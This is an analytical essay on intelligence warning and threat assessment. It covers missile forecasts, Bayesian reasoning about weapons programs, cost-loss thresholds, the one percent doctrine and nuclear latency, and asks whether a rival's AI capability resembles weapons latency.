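Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, explained that the commissioners faulted analysts for relying too much on hard evidence of what a country had already achieved, and for expecting every country to develop missiles in the slow, heavily tested way the Soviets had. A poorer state might instead buy or steal the technology and deploy a missile with little testing. The commissioners wanted analysts to set out such alternative paths, look for evidence that would rule each one out, and assess the consequences of those they could not rule out. This might give earlier warning than waiting for a test or a deployment.

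This method resembles the reasoning that went wrong on Iraq, where analysts also demanded proof of a negative, but it involved studying an alarming possibility without necessarily believing it. The commissioners wanted leaders to know how bad the threat could be if analysts' main assumptions were wrong, as well as how bad it was if they were right. In the Iraq estimate, the agencies presented the alarming version as their best judgment.

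Six weeks after the report, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan in a failed attempt to launch a satellite. The third stage surprised American analysts, and the commission appeared to have been right. The agencies adopted part of its approach in their 1999 estimate of missile threats through 2015. They stated both what each country "could" do and what it was "likely" to do. They judged that by 2015 the United States would most likely face an ICBM threat from North Korea, probably one from Iran and possibly one from Iraq.

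Some analysts dissented from the new format because they thought that giving so much prominence to missiles a country "could" build gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. Even the "likely" judgments varied widely. On Iran, some analysts expected an ICBM test before 2010, while others thought there was less than an even chance of one by 2015.

The forecasts had mixed results. North Korea's next long-range rocket, which the agencies had thought it could test as early as 1999, first flew in 2006 and failed in under a minute. North Korea first tested an ICBM successfully in July 2017, two years after the period covered by the 1999 estimate, and it has since tested larger ones and solid-fueled ones. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009, but more than 25 years after the commission's report it had carried out no publicly confirmed ICBM test. In 2025 the US Defense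 Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could have a militarily useful ICBM by 2035 if it decided to build one. Iraq never came close to having one, and the 2003 invasion ended the possibility. The 1995 forecast that the commission had attacked proved correct for the full fifteen years it covered.

None of this proves the commission wrong, because it said only what would be possible within a certain time of a decision, and outsiders still do not know exactly when, or whether, each government decided. The main weakness of such a warning is that it can stand for decades without anyone being able to show that it was mistaken. The commission's warning was still useful in the North Korean case, because North Korea did build the missile and the United States had begun work on defenses well before then.

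### How leaders and intelligence services infer intentions

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used thousands of archival documents to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the United States under Presidents Carter and Reagan judged the Soviet Union. She compared several explanations of how observers infer a rival's long-term political intentions. Observers might look at the size of the rival's armed forces and how it changes, at whether its military doctrine is offensive or defensive, or at actions that involve sacrifice or risk, such as signing a binding treaty or sending troops abroad. Her own explanation, selective attention, was that different observers notice different things.

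The archives mostly supported her explanation. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings, and on information that fitted their existing beliefs. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, came away from his talks with Adolf Hitler in 1938 believing Hitler would keep his word. Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev through their summits, while American intelligence agencies still saw little change in Soviet aims. The agencies focused on military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to measure. Neither habit was reliably better, since Chamberlain's impression was disastrous and Reagan's was largely right.

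Yarhi-Milo's finding can be consistent with the Cuba and India cases, where analysts knew the capability and discounted it. She studied how observers judged a great power's general aims over several years, while the analysts of 1962 and 1998 had to predict a single decision. An agency can infer from a rival's arsenal that the rival is ambitious and still believe that it will not take one particular risk. Her sample is also small, with three historical episodes, all involving leaders of major powers who received a great deal of attention.

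Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, say that American intelligence today also leans toward capabilities. They think this made sense in the past, because leaders bluff and analysts have limited time, but argue that its drawbacks are now too great. Vladimir Putin described his aims in Ukraine for years before he acted on them. Chinese leaders called for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI throughout the 2010s, but many analysts assumed that China would not or could not bear the cost, until it made its own advanced chips.

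Bick and Potter think public statements are a better guide to leaders' long-term aims than to their timing or methods, so analysts should not believe everything leaders say. Just days before he invaded Ukraine, Putin told the German chancellor that he would pull back troops. India fits this view well, since the BJP's manifesto accurately described its aims but its private assurances were misleading about when it would act.

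### The trouble with learning from famous failures

These cases cannot show which approach fails more often. Davis noted that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings, so most of the lessons come from failures. Kent believed that formal estimates had correctly predicted other governments' behavior in hundreds of cases. The assumption that Soviet leaders would avoid reckless risks failed badly in 1962, but it was presumably right in most other years of the Cold War, and governments do not appoint commissions to study correct predictions that nothing would happen.

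Misses are also easier to notice than overestimates, because a war or a nuclear test reveals them, while an overestimate may go undetected until satellites or an occupying army can check it. A successful warning may also look like a false alarm. If American protests did stop India's test in 1995, they prevented the event that would have confirmed the analysts' warning.

It is also not always clear what counts as a failure. *On the Accuracy*, an essay on judging intelligence estimates, imagines analysts who predict 500 Soviet missiles when the true number is 510. Almost everyone would call that a success, but the author asks how large the gap would have to be before the estimate was plainly wrong. The Army and Navy's forecast of 50 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was by far the best available, yet it was more than ten times too high if the true number was about four.

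## How much should a capability raise the alarm?

A capability is strong evidence of a weapons program only if states with a program are much more likely to have it than states without one. Analysts can quantify this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. This section uses one example throughout, and all its numbers are invented.

### A worked example

Suppose analysts think there is a 2% chance that a rival is running a secret biological weapons program. The rival's leading laboratory then builds a model that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. The analysts estimate that 95% of states with such a program would cross it, but so would 80% of comparable states without one, because drug companies want the same model.

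In 1,000 cases like this one, the rival would have a program in 20 and cross the threshold in 19 of those. It would have no program in the other 980, but would still cross the threshold in 784 of them. Only 19 of the 803 crossings, or about 2.4%, would involve a program, so learning that the rival has crossed the threshold barely raises the estimate from 2%.

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of CIA research on the method, wrote the rule in terms of odds:

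Revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a program, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Here the ratio is 95% divided by 80%, or about 1.19, so the prior odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 41, which is again a probability of 2.4%.

A minister who hears that 95% of weapons programs would cross the threshold may wrongly conclude that the rival is 95% likely to have a weapons program, a mistake psychologists call the inverse fallacy. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school problems in which they judged which of two groups a stranger belonged to. Their probabilities for the two groups should have added up to 1, but the average total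 was 0.91. After a short lesson in counting imaginary cases, as with the 1,000 above, it was 0.99. Mandel tested the trainees immediately after the lesson and had no comparison group, but an older experiment suggests that the benefit can last. In that experiment, described in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, people who had learned to count cases were still accurate five weeks later, while people who had learned only the formula fell from about 60% correct to about 20%.

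Crossing the threshold barely changes the chance that a program exists, but the minister also needs to know whether a program would work. Risk here means the chance that a program exists multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, much like Singer's formula for perceived threat. If a program had a 5% chance of success without the new model, the risk was 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. If the model raises the chance of success to 50%, the risk is 2.4% × 50%, or about 1.2%. The risk has grown nearly twelvefold, and almost all of the growth comes from the chance of success. An intent-based analyst who reports little change and a capability-based analyst who reports much greater danger can therefore both be correct.

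Now suppose a source reports that army officers have taken over a pathogen laboratory. Analysts would expect to see this program indicator in 40% of real programs and 2% of other cases, so its likelihood ratio is 20. The report raises the chance of a program to about 33% and the risk to about 16%. A program is still less likely than not because innocent cases far outnumbered programs to begin with. If analysts search for the indicator and don't find it, the chance of a program falls to about 1.5%.

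| What the analysts know | Chance of a program | Chance that it succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threshold | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Threshold crossed | 2.4% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Threshold crossed, indicator found | 33% | 50% | 16% |
| Threshold crossed, indicator sought but not found | 1.5% | 50% | 0.7% |

Many analysts dislike expressing probabilities as numbers. Zlotnick reported the complaint that they would never agree on the figures, and the reply that they disagree just as much when they use words. Grabo noted that even people who have discussed the same evidence at length interpret words like "probably" and "might" quite differently. She also described strong resistance to putting precise numbers on fast-changing situations. That resistance is reasonable if a reader might mistake an invented 2% for a measurement, but less so as an objection to asking how common a piece of evidence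 would be among innocent states.

### When is a risk large enough to act on?

Under the simple cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use, people should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates the rule with Aesop's fable. If six villagers answer the boy's cry, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf would eat about three sheep worth $200 each, for a total of $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should call out whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. He could then be wrong as often as nine times in ten and still give good advice.

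In the weapons example, suppose the loss from a successful program is 100. A precaution with a loss of 1, such as better disease surveillance, is worth taking once the risk passes 1%. An attack with a loss of 50, counting deaths, retaliation and damaged alliances, needs a risk above 50%. Crossing the threshold brings the risk to 1.2%, which justifies the precaution but is far too low to justify the attack. The indicator raises the risk to 16%, which justifies measures with a loss of up to 16. Even proof of a program would bring the risk only to 50%, where the attack would break even. A warning can therefore justify preparation without coming close to justifying force, which is the basic case for matching the response to the level of risk.

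The rule counts only the loss that an action would avert. If the precaution averted half the loss, it would be justified only at a risk of at least 2%, and the threshold alone would no longer be enough to justify it. An attack that averted half the loss would be justified only if the loss were otherwise certain.

### Changing the assumptions

The precaution is only narrowly justified. If the prior chance of a program were 1% instead of 2%, the risk after the threshold would be about 0.6%, too low to act on. The same would be true if the model raised the chance of success only to 20%. How much AI helps a weapons program succeed therefore matters at least as much as whether the rival has one.

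The conclusion changes more if the threshold and the program are strongly linked, because the capability is then something like a program indicator. Suppose the rival has built a narrow tool for modifying pathogens, with few commercial uses, and only 10% of states without a program would have built it. The chance of a program would rise from 2% to about 16%, and the risk to about 8%.

The technology could also influence the decision, since a government that had never wanted biological weapons might become interested once they were cheap. Zlotnick called such evidence causal, because it can change a rival's policy as well as reveal it. He cited President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying the formula mechanically might reason that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were coming, and so raise the odds of missiles, even though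 Kennedy hoped the warnings would lower them. Zlotnick advised analysts to imagine even odds before the event and estimate directly what they would be afterward. If an analyst thinks the new model would turn even odds into two to one, the chance of a program in the example rises to about 4% and the risk to about 2%.

The indicator may be weaker than it looked, because it may not be independent of the AI. A country with a booming AI-driven biology industry will buy more laboratory equipment and hire more specialists, some of them from the army. If 10% of innocent states at this level showed the indicator, instead of 2%, seeing it would raise the chance of a program only to about 9%. Zlotnick described a similar problem with troop movements. By the time a large country moves its forces toward a small neighbor's border, analysts have often already concluded that it is applying extreme pressure.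 The movements then seem almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Counting the same evidence repeatedly inflates the estimate. If the rival released ten models and an analyst multiplied the odds by 1.19 each time, the estimated chance of a program would climb from 2% to about 10%. But the releases are mostly evidence of the same fact, that the rival has a strong AI industry. Analysts who maintain a standing warning would be especially prone to this mistake, because they would see new models several times a year.

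A rival may also hide its indicators. If good security means that only 5% of real programs show the sign, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a program only from 2.4% to 2.3%. That is still above 1%, so the precaution remains justified. After 1991, American analysts were no longer reassured by a lack of evidence in Iraq, and that part of their reasoning was sound. But they also came to treat Iraq's denials roughly as evidence of a program. Even if concealment were perfect, finding nothing would not raise the estimate above about 2.4%.

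### The one percent doctrine

The cost-loss rule can justify an attack at an alarmingly low risk when the possible loss is enormous. If the loss from a successful program were 10,000 instead of 100, an attack costing 50 would be justified at a risk of 0.5%, and the rival would have exceeded that risk merely by crossing the threshold. If the loss were unlimited, any risk above zero would justify any finite cost.

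Dick Cheney, the American vice president, took a similar position two months after the September 11 attacks. He had learned that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden. Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty, according to *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Jeremy Waldron's 2008 review in the London Review of Books of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The journalist Ron Suskind, who reported the remark, called this the one percent doctrine.

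The doctrine is partly right. Grabo thought some dangers are terrible enough to call for action even when their probability is low. She thought that an estimate in early December 1941 of a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet. But dispersing a fleet takes little effort and harms nobody, and the doctrine goes further by treating a 1% chance as a certainty. In the weapons example, it would have applied before the rival built the model, since the chance of a program was already 2%. It would have required the same response in all 1,000 cases, 980 of them innocent, and later evidence could not have changed that response if it left the chance above 1%.

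Sunstein's main objection, as Waldron presents it, is that the doctrine ignores the downsides of the response. Acting against one danger can create others, which Sunstein calls substitute risks. Waldron applies this to the invasion of Iraq, which was launched over weapons that did not exist and led to tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths and a long occupation. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, another review of the book, gives Sunstein's example of a long war against terrorism that creates more terrorists.

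The objection is strongest when the possible losses are very large, which is also when the doctrine seems most persuasive. If the loss is still 10,000 but the attack has a 2% chance of starting an equally destructive war, the expected cost of attacking rises to 50 plus 200. Attacking is then justified only if the risk from the rival is at least 2.5%, and it is 1.2%. As the possible losses grow, ordinary costs matter less, and the decision depends on which course is more likely to end in disaster. Grabo made the same point about nuclear war, noting that fear of provoking one could outweigh fear of a surprise attack.

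Leaders may follow something like the doctrine without adopting it. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argued that when an outcome is frightening enough, people disregard how unlikely it is and exaggerate the benefits of preventing it. An engineered plague may well be frightening enough, so a minister might react to a 1.2% risk much as he would to a 16% risk.

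### The cry-wolf problem

A correct policy of warning can still produce warnings that nobody heeds. If analysts warned whenever a rival crossed the threshold, they would warn in 803 of the 1,000 imaginary cases, and in about 98% of those the rival would have no program. The precaution would still be worth taking on average, but most ministers would see only a long series of false alarms.

Grabo thought that each seemingly false warning makes people more likely to doubt or ignore the valid one, as the Dutch and French did in 1940. She therefore called it "totally erroneous" to think that warning means always presenting the worst case. A rival can also make analysts less alert on purpose. Copple recounts that, from the late 1960s, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing troops there. In 1973 it called up reservists and, shortly before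 attacking, announced the release of 20,000 of them.

Roulston and Smith worked out when a forecaster should warn if false alarms reduce compliance. In their model, people always obey a forecaster who warns only when certain, and obey less often the lower the probability at which the forecaster warns. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost when the risk is 1%, and users are mildly intolerant of false alarms. If the forecaster warns at 1%, only about 40% of users respond. Raising the threshold to about 30% brings the response up to nearly 80% and cuts the average total cost by more than half, even though the forecaster no longer warns of many risks worth acting on.

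That result holds when confident forecasts are fairly common. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because those users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are rare. Secret weapons programs probably fit this case. Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters state the probability and let users decide.

An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, gives this advice some support. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that produced false alarms at different rates. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. However, participants in such a task soon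 find out whether the roads froze, whereas a minister might wait decades to learn whether a rival had a weapons program.

The United States has tried something close to a standing warning. After September 11 it introduced a color-coded scale of terrorist threat, from green to red. In eight years officials changed the level 17 times but never set it at either of the two lowest, according to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*. In 2009 a government task force found that the public was at best indifferent to the system and at worst showed a "disturbing lack of public confidence" in it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. The constant alert was not the only cause of this reaction, since critics also suspected political motives. A minister who is briefed privately and given reasons may also stay attentive longer than travelers hearing airport announcements.

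The replacement, described in the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011), gives every alert an end date, after which officials must extend it or let it lapse. End dates fit Zlotnick's observation that evidence about a government's policy loses value with time, because governments change their minds. But four years after the new system began, *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that it had never issued an alert.

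## Is AI capability a form of weapons latency?

Governments have lived for decades with rivals that could build nuclear weapons but had not done so, a condition specialists call latency. If powerful AI puts a state in a similar position, the nuclear record might show how alarmed other governments should be. The comparison is partly valid, but it is weakest on the features that let outsiders measure nuclear latency.

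### What makes a state latent

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the explosive material. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want around 90%. Enrichment plants raise the concentration, today mostly with centrifuges. Reprocessing plants provide another explosive material, plutonium, by separating it from spent reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant can also make fuel for power stations, so a country may own one without wanting a bomb.

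Before scholars settled on this bottleneck, their counts of latent states ranged from 34 to 69. Some counts relied on general industrial indicators. One such index gave Colombia and Peru the top score for 2001, although neither could make bomb material. Scott Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* quotes a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months".

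Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted enrichment and reprocessing plants. They searched the records of 69 countries that had built a research reactor, required at least two independent sources for each plant, and found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* now lists 253. Ten of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons. Another dozen had plants with some military purpose but never built an arsenal.

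These figures allow a version of the Bayesian calculation. All ten countries that built arsenals had such a plant, but so did 21 of the other 59, or about 36%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Learning that a country with a research reactor also had one of these plants would raise the chance that it ever built a bomb from about 14% to 32%. The calculation is crude, partly because some countries built the plant after deciding on the bomb, but it suggests that even the most sensitive nuclear technology is only moderate evidence of a weapon.

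### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need to go from a decision to a defined weapons milestone. For uranium, the usual milestone is enough highly enriched material for one bomb. Analysts can calculate it from the size of the state's stock, how enriched the stock already is, and the capacity of the centrifuges:

Breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ enrichment work done per day

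Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then:

Work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose a country has an enrichment plant that can do 10,000 SWU a year. The country wants 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, roughly enough for one bomb, and the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

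| Starting material | Stock needed | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,460 kg | 4,820 SWU | 176 days |
| Enriched to 5%, as for power reactors | 477 kg | 1,390 SWU | 51 days |
| Enriched to 20% | 114 kg | 462 SWU | 17 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 38 kg | 113 SWU | 4 days |

About 70% of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade goes into reaching 5%, which is why a stock of ordinary reactor fuel shortens breakout so much, and why Iran's stock of 60% uranium caused alarm before the attacks of 2025. The table leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon, which could be months or longer. But inspectors can measure every quantity in the table, so two analysts who disagree about a country's intentions can still agree on its breakout time.

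### Hedging and the case of Japan

Hedging means deliberately keeping a weapons option open without taking it up. Ariel Levite, an Israeli arms control specialist, introduced the idea in 2002. He defined it as a national strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the ability to acquire nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical capacity. Under this definition, a country that owns the necessary plants is hedging only if its government also wants the option.

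A country can acquire nuclear latency without such a strategy, as a by-product of its nuclear power industry. The nonproliferation rules permit this, which is one reason Whitlark and Mehta (2019) thought latency might spread.

Japan fits both descriptions. With few fossil fuels, it built a large nuclear industry and began reprocessing its reactor fuel for reuse. It accepts international inspections, and no serious analyst thinks it has a bomb, but it holds tonnes of separated plutonium. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 1999 that Japan could build a crude device within a year, while other estimates range from under six months to two years.

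Levite considered Japan the leading example of a hedger. An internal policy paper from 1969 gives this view some support. In it, Foreign Ministry officials wrote that Japan would forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. The paper became public only decades later. No one could have told from the nuclear plants alone whether Japan was hedging, because a government that cared only about electricity might have built the same ones.

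### Does latency help a state?

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter from a later book by Fuhrmann, sets out three ways in which an unarmed state might deter attack:

- It can threaten to build a bomb if others challenge it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that whether his country would have to do so "depends least of all on Yugoslavia".
- It can threaten to build a bomb during a war and then use it. An enemy of Japan would have to consider this possibility.
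- It can leave others unsure whether it already has one. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander in the Gulf worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had begun a crash program after invading Kuwait, but never finished a bomb.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 and found that a latent state was nearly 40% less likely than a similar non-latent one to be the target of a militarized dispute. They called the result preliminary. Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found that latency gave no significant protection from violent disputes and that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted threats and displays of force as well as violent disputes, which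 may explain part of the disagreement. Neither study can easily separate the effects of latency from the dangers that led some states to seek it.

States have also used latency as a bargaining chip. In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) found that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons, but that the tactic failed for many others. Volpe argued earlier, in *Atomic Leverage* (2017), that there is a "sweet spot" for bargaining, because a state with too little latency cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much cannot credibly promise to stop.

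An AI power would have particular trouble with the promise. A country can ship its enriched uranium abroad and still generate electricity with imported fuel, but it is hard to imagine a major economy giving up its AI models in return for a trade deal.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Computing power, or compute, is the closest thing in AI to fissile material. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a study of large general-purpose models, or foundation models, compares tracking compute with tracking uranium. Advanced chips are scarce and expensive, and only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the best ones. Training a leading model also uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which satellites and sensors may detect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also considers large training runs sensible to monitor, at least for now.

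But compute is a much poorer measure of a weapons option than enriched uranium. Uranium has few uses, and its enrichment level gives some indication of which one a state intends. The same chips can serve a bank, a film studio, a vaccine laboratory or an army. Fissile material also has to be part of a nuclear weapon, whereas the chips used to design a pathogen don't become part of it. A trained model, unlike uranium, can also be copied. Its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, fit in files small enough to steal, so a state could acquire a capable model without owning the data center that trained it.

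The compute needed for a given ability also keeps changing. Daley pointed out that better algorithms can reduce it, and that letting an existing model reason for longer can add abilities without a new training run. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb varies with the design, but it does not fall sharply every year. Daley therefore treated a compute threshold as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability.

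Nuclear latency also refers to one kind of weapon, which engineers have known how to build since 1945. General AI research capability might help with a pathogen, a nerve agent, a cyber weapon or something nobody has thought of yet. Each would need different equipment, materials and tests. A country with a large drug industry was already partway to a biological weapon before it had useful AI, so AI is probably better described as shortening the latency the country already has. How much time AI saves depends on which other steps are slow, such as growing the agent or testing a way to spread it.

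For the same reason, analysts cannot calculate an AI breakout time as they can for uranium. They have no agreed unit for the remaining research and no reliable figure for how much of it a model can do in a day. Hickey noted that developers can often foresee a model's general improvement but not its progress in a particular field. Experts can still estimate how long a specific project would take with AI, but they would be relying on judgment, and two analysts could easily differ by years.

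Hickey suggested one quantity that might help, a conversion rate between civilian and military progress. If a model's civilian capabilities improve by x percent and its military capabilities improve by y percent as a result, the rate is y/x. A rate near 1 would mean almost all civilian progress carries over to military uses. Hickey thought the rate was low in 2024, partly because models were too unreliable for many military jobs, but expected it to rise if models began to speed up science and engineering. That estimate is now too old to rely on, and there is no accepted way to measure the rate.

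Inspection is the last point of comparison. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked alike from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation, because the missiles carried different numbers of warheads. Treaties can also make inspection easier. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes rules that required states to open roofs so that satellites could see missiles, or to limit the number of certain types of building.

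Inspectors could visit a data center and count its chips, but they would learn little about what the chips were for. A model answering questions about vaccines gives off no radiation that distinguishes it from one answering questions about toxins. To learn more, the inspectors would need to see what the chips were running. Hickey also warned that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon was using, because its owner could easily change the software afterward.

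### The dead zone

AI's dual-use nature may not fully explain how it differs from nuclear technology, because sources disagree on how easily civilian and military nuclear work can be separated. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) roughly supports the dual-use explanation, rating nuclear technology as separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classes civilian and military nuclear work as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel or bomb material, and asks why states accepted inspections anyway.

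Their answer involves two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two uses follow different paths of development, how states deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see is likely to reveal other military or commercial secrets when integration is high.

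Nuclear technology has low distinguishability but low integration. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns a lot about that plant but very little about the country's tanks or car factories. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections for industrial espionage, but they saw that inspections could also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

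A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely used in both sectors. States would need intrusive inspections to trust an agreement, but cannot accept such inspections. Anti-satellite weapons are the clearest case, and several rounds of talks on them failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle banned as a weapon. By 1984 the Reagan administration was arguing that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections would expose too much sensitive information.

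To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so the list produced 29 cases. They rated each case as high or low on both properties, then examined any agreements, failed negotiations and internal debates. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately, and five were neutral.

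Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970, and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in these cases was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than the totals make it look. Vaynman and Volpe both devised the theory and rated the cases, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One of those is motor vehicles, for which they list no attempt to negotiate limits, so the lack of an agreement is little evidence about inspections. AI is not in the data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI in their conclusion. That extrapolation is plausible because AI seems to have both properties to an unusual degree, but it is still a prediction.

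They developed the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they rejected proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency because effective inspections might require access to a developer's algorithms and training data. They also thought AI lacked the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialized factories, citing China's progress despite its limited access to chips. This is hard to reconcile with Hickey's point about ASML. Perhaps chips are a real but imperfect choke point for training the most advanced models, and much less of an obstacle to using a model that already exists.

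A technology can move within this scheme, and perhaps out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 they could do so easily, because the Soviet Union had put its missiles in underground silos and was building larger rockets for space. Vaynman and Volpe hope that governments could deliberately make military AI easier to recognize, through a cartel of leading states and companies.

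In Hickey's analysis, distinguishability is very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for military hardware. So an outsider has a fair chance of recognizing an AI system once it is inside a missile, but much less chance of recognizing the purpose of a research model. This makes warning harder, because a weapons breakthrough would begin in research.

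The dead zone also makes a state's refusal to admit inspectors weak evidence of a weapons program. When a state with a small civilian nuclear program turns inspectors away, analysts have some reason for suspicion, because an innocent state would usually lose little by letting them in. But a state that refuses to open its leading AI laboratory may just be protecting its most valuable company.

### "AI latency" as a European policy

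In Europe, "AI latency" has recently come to mean something that has little to do with weapons. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argued that Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models but should be able to build a "good enough" one quickly if it lost access to them. They borrowed the idea from nuclear strategy and named Japan as its clearest example.

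The plan has five parts. A group of willing countries would learn to adapt models with freely available weights, invest in shared computers and datasets, and train people in every stage of building a model. Their governments would practice switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance which events, such as sudden export restrictions, would count as a crisis and trigger a rapid build-up.

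The European plan would give Europe the means to build an AI model it had not built, whereas a latent weapons state has the means to build a weapon. A country could have either kind of latency without the other. The plan is openly a form of hedging, but against a supplier cutting off access.

The plan includes government computing reserves, a pool of trained specialists and an agreed trigger, which Ward-Jackson and McBride compare to NATO's mutual defense clause. They say the plan would also provide "deterrence". An analyst in a rival country who took the nuclear vocabulary literally could mistake this insurance policy for a weapons option, especially if the same countries were also expanding research on pathogens.

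### Can outsiders recognize hedging?

In the nuclear field, outsiders have some clues to whether a country is seeking weapons. It may build an enrichment plant when it has no reactors to fuel, or when it could buy fuel abroad for much less. It may also build the plant in secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 21 of the 31 latent countries had built at least one plant covertly, and that all 21 arguably had a dedicated weapons program at some point. Purely civilian plants tended to be public from the start. These signs are better at revealing an active program than a patient hedger, as Levite described Japan, but they narrow the possibilities.

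Most of these warning signs are of little use for AI. Private companies build enormous data centers before they have the customers to fill them, so apparent overcapacity is not suspicious. Companies also keep their models and methods secret to protect their profits. A country that insists on its own model when it could rent a foreign one may have good civilian reasons to worry about its supplier, as the European plan shows.

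Hickey observed that the data used to fine-tune a model for a particular task reveals more about its owner than the general data used to train it initially. A model that a defense institute had fine-tuned on how pathogens spread through the air would deserve attention, although the institute might be working on defenses. Production equipment with no product to make, or research on delivery, would also deserve attention. An analyst who found several of these might reasonably suspect hedging, but most of that evidence would come from outside the AI industry.

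A government could also hedge with AI almost by accident. Nuclear hedging usually requires a decision to build an expensive plant or keep one open, and that decision may leave a record like the Japanese paper of 1969. A government that supports AI for economic growth gets any weapons option at no extra cost. Its AI industry would look the same whether its leaders had never discussed the option or were quietly pleased to have it.

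## What does a rival's AI capability show about its weapons?

To field a new weapon, people have to come up with the idea, design it, test the design in experiments, produce it in quantity, test the finished weapon, find a way to deliver it and train forces to use it. By late 2026 AI had clearly sped up work that people do at a computer, which includes most of the work of coming up with ideas and much of the design work. The evidence on whether AI speeds up experiments is mixed, and there is very little evidence on the later stages. A rival's general AI research capability is therefore much better evidence of how many designs it could produce than of how many weapons it could field.

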